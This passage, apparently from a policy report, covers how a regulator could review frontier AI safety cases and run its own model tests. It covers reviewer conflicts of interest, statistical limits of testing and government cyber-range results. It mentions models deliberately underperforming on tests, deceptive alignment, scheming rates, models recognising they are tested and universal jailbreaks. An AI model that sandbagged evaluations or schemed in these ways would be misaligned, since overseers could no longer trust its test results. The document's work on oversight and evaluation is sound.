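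Recusal is sometimes not enough to manage a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency, and intended to stay on while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In a September 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether it considered any conflict too serious for recusal. ARIA does not approve AI models, but if the head of a body that does also worked for a developer, the conflict would affect too many decisions for recusal to work.

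Conflicts of interest can also arise without anyone changing jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million of public money the Treasury announced for it. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, and the credits may help it do so. But a regulator that depended on gifts of this size would risk losing them if it refused to approve a donor's model.

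Reviewers who hope to join a developer later may go easy on it. Or they may be stricter, since a company might want to hire the person who found the worst flaw in its last safety case. Former reviewers can also improve safety work inside companies. A lifetime ban on joining a developer would deter many good applicants, because so few employers do this kind of work. A better rule would take reviewers off a developer's cases as soon as they discuss a job with it, and require them to wait before starting the job.

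The regulator should pay departing reviewers while they wait to join a developer, or the waiting rule will mostly deter people without savings. If 16 reviewers left each year, half of them for developers, paying those eight for six months at £100,000 a year would cost £400,000. After six months, much of what they knew about rival companies' unreleased models would be out of date.

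## Reviewing the developer's argument

A reviewer has to find out whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion. If she starts at the first page and notes her doubts as she goes, she will tend to judge only what the developer chose to discuss. A fixed procedure helps her notice what the developer left out.

### Eight steps

Safety engineers have published several review procedures, including one by Tim Kelly of the University of York in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams. The table sets out a procedure that would suit a regulator of frontier models.

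| Step | What the reviewer does | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the scope | Compares the use described in the case with the developer's real plans | The tests covered a chat product, but programmers will get access too |
| 2. Restate the claim | Writes the top claim and its threshold in one sentence of her own | No possible finding would show the claim to be false |
| 3. Map the argument | Draws each claim with the claims and evidence beneath it | Some claims have nothing beneath them, and some evidence supports no claim |
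| 4. Test each inference | Supposes the lower claims are true and asks whether the upper one could still be false | The developer lists hazards but does not argue that the list is complete |
| 5. Trace the evidence | Opens the raw results behind each summary | A summary cites another summary |
| 6. Search for defeaters | Looks for reasons to doubt the case, especially ones the developer left out | The developer raises only the doubts it can answer |
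| 7. Judge the remaining doubt | Considers all the open doubts together | The developer calls each doubt minor and never adds them up |
| 8. Write down the reasons | Records what she accepted, what she did not, and why | The case gives her conclusions to copy but no reasons to assess |

The regulator can leave the format to the developer. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors in its guide *Safety cases* to look for a logical argument backed by evidence and not to insist on any particular notation. ONR also expects a company to point out the weaknesses in its own case and to disclose where it used AI to write or analyse the case. Disclosing AI use matters even more when the company makes frontier models, because its models can write a long, fluent argument for almost any conclusion.

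### An early template for hacking risks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could argue that its model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They offered the template as a proof of concept and acknowledged that some of its claims might be false.

The argument starts with a broad claim about cyber risk and ends with test scores. It first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the AI model cannot make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

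To support the claim, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer must show that the model did not beat the apprentice's score, that results on the exercises are a good predictor of ability in real attacks, and that the testers measured the model's full ability.

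The claim no longer holds for the strongest models. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so without a human attacker directing them, and nobody could credibly argue that such a model is too weak to help a novice. Goemans and colleagues had also left attacks by AI systems acting alone out of the template because they considered such attacks speculative at the time. The developer of a model this capable would need a control or trustworthiness argument instead.

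The template is still useful for weaker models. Reviewers can also practise on it, because a safety case about biological weapons would probably use the same chain of risk models, substitute tasks and test scores.

### Working through the template

The reviewer starts with the scope, which Goemans and colleagues leave for the developer to fill in. They note that a model with published weights needs a more cautious case. The reviewer should also ask whether customers will be able to retrain the model or connect it to tools, and how long the case is supposed to hold. A scope of just "general release" omits these details.

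The top claim in the template is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoided a number because they thought tying test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than the science allows. But a reviewer cannot test whether a risk is "unacceptable". She might restate the claim as "a technical non-expert using this model cannot attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice could", which evidence could show to be false. The restated claim also raises the question of whether the public should tolerate attackers who fall just short of an apprentice, which no test can answer.

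When she maps the argument, she finds several levels of claims in the branch on conventional attacks but only one claim in the branch on novel attacks. The evidence for that claim is that the developer will monitor for new threats, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is the gap in reasoning that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

Monitoring can show, at best, that the developer would notice a novel attack and stop it in time, not that the model is unable to carry one out. An inability argument is supposed to hold without any safeguards, so this branch is a control argument, and it fails altogether for a model whose weights anyone can download.

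The division into conventional and novel attacks also needs careful review. Goemans and colleagues point out that the two categories cover every possible attack by definition. Any attack the developer failed to think of therefore falls into the branch for novel attacks, which has the weaker support.

The developer's argument also depends on which risk models it tests. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. A reviewer could accept every test result and still doubt that inference. An AI model might be of little use for teaching novices but save an expert weeks of tedious work. It might also let an attacker of ordinary skill hit thousands of targets instead of one. Goemans and colleagues list the volume of attacks among the questions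 for further research.

Suppose a developer reports that non-experts using its model scored below the apprentices. The reviewer asks for the raw results and finds that, of 40 exercises, non-experts with only an internet search solved 4, non-experts with the model solved 10, and apprentices solved 12. The result is below the threshold, but the model closed three-quarters of the gap between non-experts and apprentices. If the 40 exercises are a random sample of the relevant tasks, the true success rate with the model could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent. The apprentices' 30 per cent lies well within that range, so the test results don't establish that non-experts with the model fall below the threshold.

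The reviewer should also find out who the volunteers were. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in a study may lack the determination of real attackers. They recommend that outsiders check the records of individual test runs and the account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

The template includes several defeaters. Testers under commercial pressure might pick exercises that the model does badly on. A hostile state might retrain the model on a collection of security flaws that the testers do not have. Some attack methods are secret, so the developer may not know to test for them. A developer might hesitate to shut down a profitable product, and a novel attack could do its damage before anyone reacts. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some of these, such as stricter thresholds, but leave others for a full safety case.

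The reviewer has to add doubts of her own. For example, an attacker might use one company's model to find flaws and another's to exploit them, so two models that each pass review could still be dangerous in combination. She should also look for claims that the developer has simply assumed. In the template, these include the claims that the developer has identified every relevant aspect of the exercises and every important way testers might underestimate the model. Goemans and colleagues think showing that a safety analysis is complete may be the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases.

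The risk that models may deliberately underperform in a test, and so produce misleading results, has become more serious since 2024. Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models of the time could do this. A reviewer can no longer assume so and should ask what the testers did to rule it out.

By this point the reviewer may have a dozen open doubts, and it helps to sort them by who could resolve them. The developer might resolve some by adding exercises, and an intelligence agency might resolve others by comparing the risk models with secret attack methods. If nobody can resolve a doubt, the regulator needs a larger safety margin or a narrower scope. For instance, the reviewer might conclude that the evidence supports giving the model to vetted customers but not publishing its weights.

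Her written reasons should be detailed enough for a stranger to reconstruct that conclusion. For example, she would state that the reviewers accepted the claim about non-experts for one named version of the model, after the developer had added 200 exercises, and rejected the claim about novel attacks because the emergency plan depended on a team that does not work at weekends. Writing only that "the reviewers found the case adequate" would not give a stranger enough information.

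### What safety engineers think AI developers get wrong

Feakins and colleagues object to the missing step in the template, but they also argue that writers on AI have borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases while often leaving out most of the process behind them. In their field, a safety case develops from a risk assessment. Engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Someone responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

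Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model a goal that fails to capture what people want counts as a hazard only when it might cause a catastrophe, and who decides. They make a related complaint about AISI researchers' proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining. Decisions at one stage affect the others, and a reviewer who sees only one stage could miss those effects.

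Writers on AI often justify safety cases by pointing to the method's long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that these writers can no longer appeal to that record if they leave out the practices those industries rely on. The logic is sound, though the record itself is weak evidence for the method.

Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of argument they want, which claims that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events. One is a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards, and support each part with evidence.

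In the weapons example, a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its pretraining data, and the developer cannot remove all of it because there is too much data to clean completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk must then decide whether to accept what remains of it, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

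This improves on a case that begins at release, because the reviewer can ask why the developer did not filter the data more thoroughly while there was still time. But the sketch would not pass the eight steps either, and it is not presented as a case that would. Two hazardous events are not enough to support a claim about every catastrophe. The evidence is published research on safety methods, so a reviewer could not trace it to results for a particular model.

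Much work remains on deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and they suggest that the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk. If a rate of 1 per cent carried over to ordinary use, a million tasks would produce 10,000 cases of scheming. A reviewer would need to know how much harm each case could do, and whether the model had behaved better only because it recognised that it was being tested.

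### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the fleet, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

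The review's executive summary describes failures by everyone involved. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hot pipe was among these hazards. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

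Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. The equivalent argument in frontier AI would be that a new model is safe because earlier models were released without catastrophe. This is even weaker evidence than the Nimrod's record, which at least came from the same type of aircraft, because a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

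A reviewer would not have needed unusual skill to expose the problem. Mapping the argument would have shown that many hazards had no conclusion, and tracing the evidence would have required opening the reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later told nuclear engineers, in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Consultants wrote many military safety cases without ever having seen the equipment, and some made them long to justify their fees. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good.

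Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

An AI regulator could interview a few of the developer's staff to check whether the developer uses its own safety case. If the engineers who run the monitoring system have never read the case's claims about it, the developer probably wrote the case only for the regulator. The engineers may also know of ways the system fails that the case leaves out.

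Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. It did adopt other lessons, and the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable tools" in 2017.

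### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method. After studying safety cases in depth, she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), a paper opposing their use in American regulation. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

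Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for signs that it is. She wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the writers. She also thought that safety cases require an impractical amount of expertise from regulators. She believed that rules based on past experience will work better than judging each argument separately, unless someone finds a way to combat the bias.

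Others share the concern about bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that AI developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because writing safety cases has bad effects on how people think. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but a company that follows it is still under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

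Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in the same discussion (2014) why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the specialists who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. The question is fair, since anyone who checks a company's evidence can be biased. But aircraft certifiers can compare much of what they see with detailed rules that came out of earlier accidents, which is the kind of regulation Leveson prefers.

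A stronger reply for AI is that there is too little experience with frontier models for rules based on it to replace judgement entirely. So the regulator needs some protection against the bias that Leveson describes.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case also examine why the system might be unsafe. Requiring this would help, though the developer would still choose which dangers to discuss.

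Another way to review the argument is to have someone else argue the opposite case. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe for AISI, the writer of a safety case sends it to a red team, which can reject it before a decision-maker sees it. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a regulator review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British military rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave, who invented them, meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a single document with a new name and emphasis, so we can learn little from the military's decision about having an opponent make a separate argument.

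For each safety case, the regulator could pick a reviewer from outside the main team to write the best honest argument that the model is not safe enough. The reviewer would see the same evidence as the team and could demand more. The developer would reply in writing, and the regulator would have to answer each of the reviewer's points in its final decision. If this took four person-weeks per case, the 48 cases a year in the earlier staffing estimate would need 192 person-weeks, or four or five reviewers on top of the 33.

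Opposition could become a ritual in which the opponent raises a few familiar doubts and the review continues unchanged. To prevent this, the regulator could rotate the role and give credit for objections that lead to changes. It could also insert known flaws into old safety cases and compare how many the ordinary reviewers and the opponents find.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases are effective. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found little serious research on whether they are a better use of money and effort than other safety work. The main study of their effectiveness drew on interviews and earlier publications, but the publications contained little systematic evidence. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". The admission is notable because it comes from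 specialists in the method. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique.

They give several reasons for the lack of evidence. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data. No company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. The results would also depend on the type of system and the organisation, so success in one industry might not carry over to another.

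Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether the regime works. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over 20 years, the chance of no major accidents would be about 14 per cent without safety cases and 37 per cent with them. Two decades without one would therefore be only modest evidence that the regime works.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that the published data, including figures from the North Sea, do not support a claim Leveson made about accident rates. He thought her paper contained useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but did not show that they fail. However, even a clear fall in North Sea accidents after Piper Alpha would not show that safety cases caused it, because the government also changed the regulator and expanded its staff at about the same time.

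Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and how. Writing a safety case may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a developer that had an AI model write the case could produce a good document but lose most of the benefit. An AI regulator could investigate this without waiting for accidents by recording how often work on a safety case leads a developer to change its model or safeguards.

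### Judgement and numbers

At the end of a review, the reviewer has to say how much confidence the argument deserves. She can describe it in words, based on her expert judgement, or try to calculate it. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but suggest that developers might assign each claim a probability and combine the probabilities.

The arithmetic is sobering. A developer that uses the template needs at least eight claims to be true:

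- It would catch novel attacks in time.
- Its risk models cover the serious conventional attacks.
- The exercises resemble real attacks.
- The threshold matches an apprentice's ability.
- The test set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model.
- The results contain no significant errors.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.

If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of eight claims and the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance could be from 60 to 95 per cent. A case in which every step looks solid can therefore have a one in three chance of containing a false claim. The model might still be safe, but the argument would not have shown that it is.

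Such doubt matters most when the risk threshold is very low. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure that an argument for meeting this threshold is sound, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is c × r + (1 − c) × R, where c is her confidence in the argument, r is the risk if it is sound and R is the risk if it is not. In this example it is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To bring that part down to one in ten million, she would have to be 99.99 per cent sure of the argument.

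No reviewer could honestly be that sure of a long argument about a new technology. A more realistic approach is to limit the harm if the argument fails, for example by restricting who can use the model or adding a safeguard that does not depend on the same claims.

The obvious weakness of numbers like these is that the 95 per cent is itself a judgement. Researchers have tried to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s, often with Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of connected claims. Habli and colleagues do not think the past two decades of safety-case research, including this work, have brought a new theoretical understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They propose that a reviewer consider the positive support for a case, the doubts that count against it, and the doubts that remain at the end.

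A single confidence score can also hide what needs fixing. A reviewer who reports only 66 per cent confidence lets the developer know that it has to do better, but not how. The developer can act on a specific criticism, such as that the testers never retrained the model to bring out hidden abilities.

Calculation can help a reviewer decide which claims to investigate further. Suppose she is only 70 per cent sure that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and 95 per cent sure of each of the other seven claims. Her overall confidence is about 49 per cent. More testing that made her 90 per cent sure of the weak claim would raise the total to 63 per cent, while becoming 99 per cent sure of one of the others would raise it only to 51 per cent. The exact figures are unreliable, but even fairly large errors in them would not change the ranking.

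A regulator could ask several reviewers to estimate their confidence in each claim separately, before they discuss the case. If one reviewer rates a claim at 95 per cent and another at 50, they should discuss it at length, because one of them has probably noticed something the other missed. The regulator should base its decision on the written reasons and should not accept a case merely because the combined figure exceeds a set level. Once developers knew that level, they would have a strong incentive to supply probabilities that reached it.

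## Running the government's own model tests

A reviewer who doubts a developer's test results can send the safety case back and ask for better evidence, or have a government evaluator test the model. Government testing uses scarce staff, and testing a dangerous model can go wrong, as one of AISI's tests did in July 2026. But it gives the regulator evidence that the developer neither produced nor selected.

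### Why test a model twice

The developer chooses the tests, sets them up and decides how to count the results, and it loses money if they come out badly. A government evaluator need only repeat the few tests that the safety case depends on most and check whether it gets the same results.

A government's own tests sometimes confirm a developer's claims. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI put the model in its top risk tier for cybersecurity. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI's own tests supported that rating. The check would have been more valuable if OpenAI had rated the model harmless, since a company has more reason to play down a danger than to exaggerate it.

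Governments also have knowledge that they cannot share with a company, such as how a hostile state breaks into networks or at which step amateurs usually fail when making a certain pathogen. Their evaluators can build this knowledge into a test. AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when designing its hardest hacking tests (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

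A third reason is that developers' results are hard to compare, because each company uses its own tests and set-ups. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the same 70 tests of narrow hacking skills as closed models. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator considering restrictions on a closed model can use this gap to estimate how long defenders would have before people could download something similar. But the institute cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

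### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on how much access the evaluator gets, unless the law already specifies it. The table lists four levels.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer would | Whether the safeguards stop the attacks it tried |
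| Version without refusals or filters | Ask for dangerous work directly | What the model can do, as far as the testers' skill goes |
| Full internal reasoning | Read what the model writes to itself before it answers or acts | Why it failed, and whether it wrote that it was in a test |
| Weights | Retrain the model, study its inner workings, run it on government computers | What a thief or a determined customer could get out of it |

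To judge both a model's abilities and its safeguards, an evaluator has to test a version without refusals as well as the finished product. If a model does something dangerous through the public interface, the evaluator knows it can, but a failure to do it is much weaker evidence because the model may have refused a task it was able to do. Testing a version without refusals removes that doubt but doesn't show how well the safeguards work. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

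Customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text can show that a model gave up because of a broken tool, or that it found a shortcut the testers had missed. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study of the test that went wrong, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of every model they examined, and they called it crucial to understanding what had happened. They noted, however, that it is unclear how to verify this reasoning, since it comes from the model under investigation. They also could not tell whether a flaw in training explained the behaviour without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. An access agreement should therefore cover training records as well as the full reasoning.

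Developers are most reluctant to hand over a model's weights, which are their most valuable property. But without the weights, a government that wants to use classified test questions has to send them through the developer's computers. One compromise is for the developer to install the model on a government machine that prevents anyone from copying it. Another is for the developer to retrain the model to the evaluator's instructions and let the evaluator test the result, which protects the weights but not the questions.

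Evaluators can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. CAISI evaluated one such model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the month it was released. CAISI found that it was the most capable model from any Chinese developer at the time, but less capable than the leading American models.

The evaluator also has to know which version it is testing, because results can differ between versions of the same model. AISI tested one snapshot of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer one in May, and the newer one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, warns that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the model in a published test is the one they are using.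 She proposes that developers publish a hash for each version, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do.

### Setting up and running the test

Suppose the developer claims its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The evaluator could test this on a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to get from a starting point to protected data on its own.

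The evaluator first has to secure the test environment. It runs the model on isolated computers, keeps real passwords and personal data off them, and decides which outside addresses the model may reach. Staff or software should also watch the test and be able to stop it.

The next step is elicitation, in which the testers try different prompts and tools, let the model run for longer, and give it more attempts. They should plot its success against the computing power they allow it. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found the model's limit and should not report one.

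The evaluator then needs a human baseline to compare with the score. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. An estimate costs little, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Paying several professionals to attack the range from the same starting point would give the evaluator a measured time, and would also reveal mistakes in the range before a model is tested on it.

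Baselines are easy to misread. Some reports on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, compared the five hours a model took to solve it with the five months people spent building it, but as Thesis9 notes, building a test is a different task from passing it.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If the model is capable of the attack, the evaluator must measure how well the safeguards stop people from using it that way. In the earlier worked example on risk thresholds, safeguards had to stop 99 per cent of attempts, and simple arithmetic gives the test size needed to show this.

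Suppose the testers make n independent attempts and the safeguards stop all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For small p, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the safeguards stop at least 99 per cent of attempts therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, the same number given earlier for tests of ability. Showing 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000, and any failure raises the number of trials needed.

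| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show 99% | Trials needed to show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials after each failure until the overall result looks good enough, it will pass inadequate safeguards.

A test of 300 trials can also fail a developer whose safeguards meet the limit. Safeguards that stop 99.5 per cent of attempts fail half as often as the limit allows, but they would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The developer could reasonably ask for a longer test. But if each trial took a skilled person two days, 300 trials would take nearly three years of one person's work and 3,000 would take about 27 years, so evaluators have to automate most of them.

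The formula also assumes the trials are independent, which they are not with real attackers. Suppose the testers invent 30 attacks and try ten wordings of each. If a safeguard that stops one wording nearly always stops the other nine, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

A patient attacker causes a more serious problem because she learns from every failure. She might fail 299 times and then find a universal jailbreak, an input that gets the model past its safeguards on almost any request. The safeguards would have failed only once in 300 attempts, but from then on nearly every attempt by her or anyone she told would succeed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

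The evaluator should therefore report, along with the failure rate, how much skilled effort it took to find the first successful attack and how many kinds of request that attack worked for. If the developer then fixes the weakness, the evaluator has to restart the count with new attacks. Otherwise the developer could patch the 300 known attacks one by one and pass without making the model much safer against new ones.

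Developers' own figures are often much lower than 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At that rate, ten independent tries would give an attacker a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Most attackers could still fail, because one answer is seldom enough for an attack and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. To find out how well refusals and monitoring work together, the evaluator has to attack the whole system rather than test each part separately.

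### What recent government tests found

Government evaluators have published more about hacking than about most other dangers, partly because they can score a break-in objectively and simulate it without hurting anyone. The table gives the main results from 2026.

| Published | Evaluator | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts |
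| May | AISI | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | A newer Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 |
| July | AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | Kimi K3 took full control in 0 of 41 tasks and completed 1 of 10 attempts |
| December | AISI | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a task, but too few to measure how reliably it does so. Between April and May, Mythos Preview went from three successes out of ten to six on The Last Ones. If its true success rate had stayed at 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

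*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of the comparisons that governments can make. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

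The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a regulator cannot use the comparison to judge which model is more dangerous in public hands. Forkast (2026) reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards failed to block offensive hacking, and users of an open-weight model can remove safeguards anyway. A weaker model with no working safeguards might still help more criminals than a stronger one that usually refuses. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, starting with access to the network, on a deliberately vulnerable range.

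AISI's most striking result came from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find. This time it planted none, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. The median cost of a successful run was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

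Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this range. It is much less certain how the models would do against a real company, because Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so they began like an intruder who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

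Other evidence suggests that a live security team might make a considerable difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of tasks that required evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. It also found that the model could not beat fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it could beat a range built to be well defended. The two organisations probably set different standards for a hardened target, so a regulator would have to compare the set-ups to decide how much the results conflict, rather than simply pick the more reassuring one.

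The evaluator's report should therefore give the model version, the level of access, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any mistakes in the set-up. AISI disclosed the error in Zero Energy even though it weakened the headline finding. But AISI published the results two weeks after OpenAI's system card. In a safety-case regime, the regulator would need such findings before deciding on release, even if they were published later.

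### Too little effort, too little time

A test can easily make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. Even for the models that succeeded, AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". In AISI's study of Mythos 5, the older Claude model Opus 4.8 often ran out of context (the amount of text a model can work with at once), so a longer test might have recorded more misbehaviour.

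Subtler mistakes come from testers who are used to weaker models. They may stop a run after a hundred steps because earlier models never recovered beyond that point, or supply tools when a stronger model would do better writing its own. One check is to give a second team the same model and a prize for beating the first team's score. If the second team beats it easily, the first score was probably an underestimate.

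Short access periods make these problems worse. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 about a week after its release and called the assessment preliminary. A week might be enough to run existing tests, but not to develop a new one after an early result raises an unexpected question.

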